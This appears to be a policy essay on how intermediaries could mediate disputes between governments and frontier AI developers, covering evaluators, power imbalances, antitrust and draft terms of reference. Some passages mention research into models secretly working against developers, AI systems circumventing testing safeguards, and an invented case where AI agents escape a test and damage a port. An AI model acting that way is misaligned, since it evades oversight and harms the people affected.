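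Singapore also signed the statement, but its tone was milder. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that he wanted to harness AI and guard against cross-border risks, and that countries must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground. Singapore has hosted difficult meetings before, including the 2018 meeting between Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and the UN convention on enforcing mediated settlements is named after it. It could be a good host for talks to settle a dispute between a developer and another Asian government, but there is less reason to think that Washington would want its help in a dispute with an American company.

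Switzerland is the best placed of the four, since it did not sign and will host the next global AI summit in 2027. It represented American interests in Iran for decades after the United States and Iran broke off relations in 1980, a job that depends on discretion, and a Swiss ambassador chaired the contact group in Mozambique. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich, which gives Swiss officials contacts at the companies but also a reason not to upset them. The United States also has leverage over Switzerland. In August 2025 it put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, which it later agreed to lower.

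Hosting a summit differs from mediating, though, because a host wants a document that everyone will sign on the last day. France got one in November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call lacks means of enforcement. The companies were probably comfortable with it for much the same reason. Mistral is also French, so its rivals might wonder whose interests French officials had in mind.

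### Britain's offer to be an honest broker

Britain has come closest to volunteering. At the UN on 22 September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an "honest broker", citing its close ties with the United States, an improving relationship with the EU and decent relations with China and India. He was offering to mediate between countries, not between a government and a developer. His office said officials had told AI leaders that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, the Otago Daily Times reports in *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. Britain is therefore one of the governments bargaining with the developers.

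The British government had just learned how weak its bargaining position could be. The Trump administration had asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, says the company had not shared its latest Mythos model with the institute or explained why.

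The US government reversed its position in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal. When Bloomberg asked him how durable it was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The episode counts both for and against Britain as an intermediary. A request from the developers' home government was enough to exclude it, without any new law. But Britain was able to get the decision reversed within weeks, which probably few other middle powers could have done. It also has some support in the industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best nation to lead on global regulation of AI, though a company may like the idea partly because it expects lighter rules from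 Britain than from the EU.

Money and interest are the bigger problem. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) calls Britain's dependence on American technology extremely deep. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that Burnham also announced a military AI partnership with the United States on the day of the "honest broker" speech. Britain could hardly have mediated between Anthropic and the Pentagon after becoming the Pentagon's partner in military AI.

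Burnham does clearly have access to decision-makers. Over a single weekend in late November, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. As chair he will have to defend a text, so he will find it difficult to act as a neutral go-between on the same questions.

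Britain and Norway might do better together, since Norway knows how to run confidential talks and Britain knows how to test models. In November they agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI security and international governance, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But both have declared positions, so a group built around them would need at least one member that hasn't declared a position.

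### Testing a company and mediating for it

Britain's technical knowledge is mostly in the AI Security Institute, and no other candidate has as much. Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, against $10 million for the equivalent American agency. It has more than 100 technical staff, many from universities, safety organisations and the developers, and they work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The institute also has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

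Mint's columnist recommends the institute as an evaluator because it has no commercial conflicts of interest, but that does not make it a suitable mediator. In the invented negotiation over how many weeks to delay a model for testing, a testing institute wants more weeks. A developer that confided it could wait six weeks would be telling the people who would use that time for testing.

The institute's confidentiality rules would not solve this. Non-disclosure agreements stop staff from telling the press or a competitor what they learn, but the institute belongs to a government department and advises ministers. In late November Burnham asked it to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. Even if the letter contained no company's secrets, a developer could easily conclude from it that what the institute learns reaches ministers.

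Government testers could still help a group without joining it. The Mindanao agreement let the contact group bring in specialists on particular issues. Testers could fill that role here by checking a disputed technical claim and giving both parties the same answer, without hearing what either side was prepared to accept.

### Civil society and the people who fund it

Non-governmental organisations look more independent than states until one asks who pays them.

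| Body | Main source of money | What it could offer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Mostly governments | Experienced mediators who can keep talks secret | Little record of dealing with AI developers |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Philanthropic donors, at least one with a link to a developer | Leading scientists from several countries, including China | Prominent participants have taken public positions |
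| Global Network Initiative | Mostly fees from member companies | A place where companies and their critics already talk | Some developers are paying members |
| Frontier Model Forum | The developers that belong to it | Technical knowledge and direct contact with companies | It represents one side |

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, based in Geneva, kept the Mindanao group's record of the talks. Its work on AI includes a draft code of conduct for military systems, published in 2021 after discussions among experts from several countries. It also runs the Oslo Forum, an annual meeting of mediators, with Norway's foreign ministry. Of the four, it has the best claim to expertise in mediation. But a developer in dispute with a European government would want to see its list of donors first. The centre would also have to hire or borrow people who understand how a model is built.

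The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track 2 meetings of scientists that began in 2023. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites them as an example of voluntary exchanges that help experts agree despite national differences. FAR.AI, an American research organisation that helped organise the first meetings, has received grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Pentagon's lawyers would surely have found this link, though it is indirect and doesn't show that anyone influenced the discussions.

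Scientists in this field have also become advocates. In October 2026, 400 of them from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee advanced models, for tests isolated from outside networks and for a register of serious incidents. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both taken part in the dialogues, were among them. Some organisations have demanded that frontier development stop altogether, as Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records. A developer would have little reason to discuss the terms of a release with a group that opposes any release.

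Since 2008, the Global Network Initiative has brought together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors to address government demands for censorship and user data. Google, Microsoft and Meta are members. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, because it believed secrecy orders had kept the companies from speaking openly to other members. The same could happen with AI, since a developer that does classified work for its home government may be legally unable to tell an intermediary what the dispute is about.

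Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum develops safety practices and helps its members share information about threats. Governments would rightly expect it to speak for the industry that funds it. It isn't neutral between developers either. As an intermediary in February 2026, it would have had to help Anthropic keep its limits in a Pentagon contract while OpenAI, another founder, was about to make its own deal with the Pentagon.

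### Why embedded evaluators are not mediators

Developers have started admitting some outsiders for a different purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host "embedded evaluators", independent researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei had proposed the idea in an essay that month, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would host them too.

Anthropic has since given this access to six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can ask for redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction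 was justified. Evaluators on a lower tier do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

However, the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or take funding from it. Accenture could not meet that standard, so Anthropic presumably doesn't apply it to every evaluator.

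On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

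Employees may also be wary of talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Even with perfect access, an evaluator such as METR does a different job from a mediator. METR is useful because it can publish what it finds, while a mediator is useful because the parties know it won't repeat what they say. A mediator also has to adjust its proposals to what both sides could accept, but if an evaluator adjusted its findings to help the talks, nobody would have reason to believe them. Evaluators also have access to only one of the parties. METR's researchers may learn a great deal about Claude at Anthropic's offices, but they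 won't learn what the Pentagon would accept.

Testers could still shorten some arguments by supplying facts. In the dispute over export controls in June, for example, a tester both sides trusted could have examined Anthropic's security restrictions. But test results would often be uncertain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the setting of the test. An intermediary would then have to help the parties agree on what to do about a risk nobody could measure well.

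### Channels prepared before a crisis

Another obstacle is the time it takes to form a group. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The Philippine parties chose the first members of their contact group about five months after agreeing on a framework for it. A group that starts to form when a dispute becomes public will probably not be ready by the deadline.

Wilkinson and Krasodomski's March 2026 Chatham House paper makes the general case for preparing early. They think international AI governance is deadlocked and may move only after a serious crisis. They looked at the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and contacts. They recommend drafting agreements in advance, as the United States did with an amendment on refrigerant gases years before countries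 adopted a version of it in Kigali in 2016. They also want governments to set up emergency back-channels, like the hotline created between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis.

These back-channels would mainly connect decision-makers in different states. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that companies have separate emergency channels to their national governments, which bodies like the AI Security Institute already encourage, and others through industry associations. None of these channels needs a third party, because a hotline lets two sides talk directly, as they should if a model is attacking a hospital network.

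The argument about preparation still applies to intermediaries. During a quiet period, a government and a developer could agree on a few acceptable names, on confidentiality rules and on who has authority to speak for each side. They would not need a standing group, which might drift the way the Friends of Western Sahara did. Venezuela's parties could not agree on members once each was trying to win, a problem that a list written before any particular dispute would at least avoid. But nobody can be held to such a list, and a new minister may have no interest in names that a predecessor approved.

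Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that middle powers have much influence. These countries are falling further behind in AI, and their worry about losing access to the best models has made them less willing to push for strict rules. Limited influence is a bigger problem for a regulator than for a mediator, who doesn't need power over the parties. But a mediator does need to be able to tell either party something unwelcome. Norway wanted nothing that the FARC could withhold, whereas every state considered here wants access to frontier models, which both the developers and their home governments can cut off.

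## How unequal power changes the design

An intermediary group's terms can limit how much the stronger side gains from the talks themselves, but they cannot make a government and a developer equally powerful. Which side is stronger depends on who is negotiating. A developer's home government can take the developer's product off the market within days, whereas another government's power is usually limited to its own territory.

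| | Home government and its developer | Outside government and a foreign developer | Several outside governments and several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | The government can restrict exports, cancel contracts and seek new laws | The government mainly controls what happens on its territory | Strong if the governments apply the same rules |
| **Market access** | The developer can hardly give up its home market | The developer can leave a small market | Leaving every market at once would be expensive |
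| **Technical knowledge** | The developer knows more, but the government can hire testers | The developer knows far more | The governments can share testers |
| **Money** | The government is richer, though its testers may have a small budget | A large developer can outspend the ministry it is dealing with | The governments can share the cost of lawyers and testers |
| **Computing power** | The developer has more, but the government influences its supply of chips and electricity | The government usually depends on foreign suppliers | Small beside the American and Chinese totals |
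| **Ability to walk away** | The government can turn to a domestic rival | The developer loses one market, and the government may lose the best models | Each side fears that one of its own will make a separate deal |

### A home government and its developer

Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide to comply with the US export controls of 12 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada has no such power over an American developer. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser said at a closed event in Ottawa a few days later that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development.

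Washington had legal power over the developers but lacked their knowledge. On 2 June, a day after the White House issued its executive order on frontier AI, OpenAI published a complete plan for a federal law. Washington was still searching for an approach at the time (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI proposed writing several state safety laws into federal law, stopping the states from passing their own, and strengthening CAISI, the government's testing centre. A government that works from a company's draft may need help from the company's engineers to find out what the draft leaves out.

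China's government controls its developers more tightly. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, two days before trading was to begin and soon after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in one of two courts, but a Chinese developer has no realistic prospect of doing that in a national security dispute. Beijing wants its developers to catch up with American ones, however, so it has a reason not to damage them. A Chinese developer might benefit a great deal from a go-between, but the government would probably refuse one with foreign members.

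The rivalry with China also limits what American officials will discuss. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An intermediary could help an American agency and a company agree on how to test a model, but it couldn't promise Bessent that China would pause.

In talks with its home government, a developer mostly needs protection from the government's other powers. A weakness it admits to one office could influence another office's decision about exports. Before the developer discloses anything, the government should list the offices that will receive the information and promise that no others will use it. The government should put that promise in a short binding contract, even though the talks themselves are non-binding.

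### An outside government and a foreign developer

The United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary for the European Council on Foreign Relations. In 2024 the two countries released 73 advanced models between them, and the rest of the world released 13.

American developers also have reasons to serve American customers first. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* mentions three: rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, customers may misuse it, and computing capacity may run short. When Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos in April, none was outside the United States.

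Winter-Levy (2026) reports in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June controls cut off all foreign users. A developer can therefore make a promise in good faith and then be unable to keep it.

An outside government needs a deal more when the "frontier premium" is large. Winter-Levy uses this term for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open-source alternatives. If the gap is small, a ministry can switch to a free model and lose little. If it is large, refusing the developer's terms may leave the country defending itself with weaker AI than its attackers have. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks most countries are in that second position. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues instead that countries could win better terms by acting together,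 because they could credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Either view could be right for a while, because a threat that is believable in March may no longer be credible by September if a much better closed model has come out. The least a government will accept can therefore change during a negotiation.

Chatham House advises countries that rely on a superpower for AI to get the terms in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions for suspending it. It also recommends keeping enough technical staff to monitor foreign systems and using assets such as energy and market access to bargain for investment. If the developer is American, the written guarantees would have to come from the US government, because the developer can't promise how Washington will behave.

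### Several governments and several developers

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a more forceful approach than mediation. In a Project Syndicate article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to let developers into their combined markets only if they meet agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and prepare a common agenda for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

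Combining markets can change a developer's decision. Suppose five countries are each worth 4 units of profit to a developer, and meeting their requirements would cost it 10 units, however many countries impose them. If one country acts alone, the developer leaves, because it gives up 4 to save 10. If three act together, leaving would cost 12, so the developer complies. But if one of the three then drops its requirements, leaving the other two would cost only 8, which is less than complying. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to offer one member a data centre, or early access to a model, in return for easier terms. If all five countries acted together, the developer would still comply after two such defections.

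It is doubtful that enough countries would join. ECFR finds that most middle powers are currently uninterested in regulating AI together, and it names Japan and India, both on LaForge and Orr's list, as countries that put innovation first. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the pursuit of leverage over AI development unrealistic and argues that safety advocates in these countries should work on how their own societies use AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more hopeful about middle powers' combined capital, talent, supply chains and market size, though it accepts that they cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI.

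A condition on sales also does little about models that a developer uses only internally. The statement that the President of Finland published in September mentions AI systems circumventing testing safeguards, which can happen before a model has any customers.

Market pressure and mediation could work together. A developer facing exclusion from several large markets has good reason to ask exactly what would satisfy the governments setting the conditions for access, and an intermediary could help it find out. Those governments would be parties to the negotiation, so the intermediaries would have to come from elsewhere.

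### Fitting the terms to the imbalance

When one side has much more legal power, the other needs a real say over who joins the group. Otherwise a home government could fill it with organisations that depend on its contracts. Each side in Mindanao had something close to a veto, but an unlimited veto would let a party in no hurry reject names for months. A better method, used by arbitration centres, is to let each side strike a fixed number of names from a list. With nine names and three strikes each, at least three remain.

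A government that knows less than the developer may need two kinds of expert. An adviser works for the government, learns what terms it would accept and helps it understand the developer's answers. A joint examiner checks disputed facts for both sides, so should not also advise the government. Outside governments have begun to discuss sharing these skills. Britain and Norway said in a November statement, published by the Cabinet Office, that they would explore exchanging best practices on testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. Hungary has pressed for independent evaluators whom governments have vetted and cleared in advance, and for a network of national contact points for when a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

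Pressure from members can make matters worse if it works on only one party. States that want access to a developer's next model can pressure a small government to settle, but they will hesitate to pressure the developer. In talks between an outside government and a foreign developer, members should therefore carry messages and suggest terms without adding rewards or threats, unless the group has members able and willing to press both sides, as the outside states did in El Salvador.

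Even if the parties split the costs equally, as under ICSID's rules, a large developer can afford many more months of talks than a small ministry. If both sides pay a fixed budget in full before the first meeting, neither can stop the talks by withholding money. If the ministry can't afford its half, another state can cover it, provided the group publishes the contribution.

The group should hold as little secret material as possible. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to agreements among developers to slow down, lists trade secrets and export controls among the legal risks, and both would matter here too. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the company's own office. Examiners should therefore find out whether they need a licence before they look at anything. They should then work on the developer's computers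 and take away only written answers. When secrecy law prevents the developer from answering, the developer should be able to tell the group so without explaining why.

No confidentiality clause can override a legal duty to disclose. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and publicly traded companies must promptly tell investors about serious events. The parties should list these duties at the start so that neither mistakes a required report for a leak.

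### When several developers attend

Competition law applies to what rival developers tell each other, even if a government invited them to talk. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that a joint promise to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output, and that the existing protection for joint research only partly addresses the problem. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming their paying subscribers. The report appeared nine days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly urged the industry to pace itself.

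Concern for safety is a weak defence against antitrust claims. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. An antitrust specialist cites this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which asked a group of experts whether developers need special protection to cooperate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help.

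Companies currently have little guidance. The US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still inviting comments on a replacement in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. That month Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in an interview that his team monitored cooperation among AI companies (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

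Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a model. Under that statement, companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical details of threats and defences, as opposed to prices, output or strategy. By analogy, developers could probably discuss a vulnerability or an incident report, but discussing release dates, investment in training or the pace of development would be riskier. OpenAI says its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* also describes a Senate proposal for a narrow exemption covering information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

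Meeting each developer separately reduces the risk but does not remove it. If an intermediary tells one developer when another will launch, a court may conclude that the intermediary organised an agreement between them. US courts found that Apple had organised such an agreement among book publishers over e-book prices. The intermediary can tell every developer what the governments want from all of them, but it should never pass on what a competitor has offered. That will frustrate developers who want to be sure their rivals face the same terms.

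The non-binding form may even increase the legal danger to developers. American courts have sometimes excused companies for conduct that a foreign government ordered, but a non-binding group can only recommend. If the talks reveal a need for a common waiting period, governments should hear each developer separately and then impose the period by law.

### Terms of reference for an invented case

Suppose a foreign developer's AI agents break out of an internal test and get into the booking system of a port. The port closes for two days and spends €6 million on repairs. The transport ministry wants the developer's logs, evidence that the fault is gone and repayment of the €6 million. It threatens to remove the developer's products from public offices. The developer says the logs contain trade secrets, and it worries that every other government will ask for the same access. These terms might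 suit them:

1. **Purpose.** The group helps the ministry and the developer discuss the logs, the repair of the fault and the port's costs. It decides nothing, and it does not discuss pending legislation.
2. **Members.** The parties list six states and three non-governmental organisations. Each party strikes two states and one organisation. Two states and one organisation from the remaining names form the group, by lot if necessary. The list excludes the developer's home government and any state that is negotiating a contract with the developer.
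3. **Confidences.** Only the organisation's mediator hears what each party would accept, and the mediator repeats nothing without permission. Members may suggest terms but may not offer rewards or make threats.
4. **Experts.** Two examiners whom both parties accept read the logs at the developer's office and give both parties the same written answers. Another government may lend the ministry an adviser, who stays outside the group.
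5. **Secrets.** The group holds no computer code or classified material. If a law prevents the developer from answering, the developer tells the group so.
6. **Money.** Each party pays half of a fixed budget in advance and gets no refund if it leaves.
7. **Legal rights.** The talks do not delay any investigation, deadline or bill. A separate binding contract obliges the developer to preserve the logs, protects confidences and stops either party from using the other's offers in court.
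8. **The home government.** If the developer's home government restricts what it can do, the developer tells the group within a day, unless the law forbids it.
9. **Publication.** The group publishes its members, funding and questions at the start. At the end it publishes the agreed terms, or states which party ended the talks. If the examiners find a continuing danger, they warn the organisations at risk immediately.
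10. **End.** The group closes after 45 days. Both parties together may extend it once, by 15 days. No member continues alone.

The contract in the seventh term is necessary because without it, a party could drop its promise of confidentiality whenever the talks went badly.

### One exchange and one breakdown

In public, the ministry demands 90 days of logs and the developer offers a written summary. Privately, the ministry tells the mediator that it could accept five days of logs, and the developer says that it could show ten if nobody takes copies.

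The examiners have not heard either figure. They see from the port's records that the agents were in its system for four days, and they ask for logs from those four days plus the day before and the day after. On day 12 the mediator asks each party whether it would accept six days of logs if the other did. Both say yes. Neither could have changed the number by exaggerating to the mediator, because the examiners chose it. But if the examiners had needed twelve days, the developer would have had to reconsider its limit, or the proposal would have failed.

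The logs show how the agents got out. The examiners repeat the test and find that the repair works. The developer then agrees to pay the €6 million without admitting liability, and the minister can cite the examiners' answers when critics ask why the government settled.

The talks could also fail. Suppose on day 20, before the examiners have seen the logs, the developer's home government decides the logs contain controlled technology and forbids the developer to show them to foreigners. The developer reports this the same day. The ministry suspects the developer asked for the order, and the group has no way to check. One member of the group proposes that experts from the home country read the logs instead. The ministry refuses because it would have to trust a government that has just blocked it. On day 31 the ministry ends the talks, and the group publishes a notice that it has done so.

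The ministry has lost a month, but it keeps all its legal powers and can stop buying the developer's products the next day. The developer must still preserve the logs in case a court or a later agreement allows someone to read them. The ministry also knows that its diplomats must now deal with another government. But it still doesn't know whether the fault is gone, and no clause in the terms could have enabled it to find out.

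### Objections to negotiating at all

Many critics would rather have governments pass laws. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) argues that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. Rules that should apply to every company, such as how soon to report an intrusion, do belong in law. But a statute can't establish what happened at one port, and the parliament of the port's country has little power over engineers abroad. The critics are right about any government that uses talks as an excuse not to legislate. Keeping bills off the agenda of the talks helps prevent this and also denies the developer a private channel for lobbying.

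Another objection is that negotiation treats companies as if they were states. One example is the G7 summit in Évian, where about a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for a closed lunch on 17 June 2026. The Next Web, citing people who spoke anonymously to CNBC, reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) compares the plan to "a kind of NATO for AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum to set testing standards. Carney agreed that the United States could lead, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

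Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the executives as "sovereigns of intelligence" sitting beside the "sovereigns of geography". It still advises governments to accept the offer of common standards, but with governments and civil society helping to write them and compliance made compulsory. It cites as models the international rules on money laundering, under which non-compliant countries risk blacklisting, and the bank capital rules that national regulators enforce. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, though the paper criticises the companies' proposal as self-serving.

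That advice is sound for standards, which affect everyone. A dispute over one incident is different, and governments already negotiate with companies over contracts and lawsuits without recognising them as states. Similarly, the Philippine government did not recognise the MILF as a state by accepting a contact group. The danger is greater when a company helps decide what the law will be, as it might if talks about one port grew into talks about national policy. A narrow purpose and fixed membership make that expansion less likely.

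Delay during talks can also benefit whichever side is already getting what it wants. In the invented case, the developer keeps selling its products while the ministry waits. The 45-day limit and the continuing investigation reduce that advantage, but only if the ministry is ready to act on day 46. A ministry that fears losing access to the developer's models may welcome the delay as much as the developer does, and the terms of the talks can't remove that fear.

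Secrecy is harder to defend to the people who were affected. The port's workers and customers would see the questions and the final terms but not what the ministry gave up to get them. A public hearing before the talks would let them say what they want, and members of parliament could question the minister in private afterwards, though neither would give the public a seat in the talks. But if everyone could watch, the developer would be unlikely to admit how its agents got out. The case for secrecy does not extend to warnings that others need, because another port with the same weakness should not have to wait 45 days for one. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies pledged on 9 November to share warnings about serious incidents.

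The hardest objection to answer is that a group cannot restrain a home government that is willing to act alone. Washington had imposed its export controls on Anthropic only five days before Amodei proposed that the United States lead the coalition. Outside governments can prepare for this in other ways, and Winter-Levy recommends that they find positions in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. An intermediary group could also invite the home government to observe the talks, to try to learn its objections before it issues an order. But the developer might then say less about its mistakes, and the ministry would reveal its position to the one government that could stop the deal.
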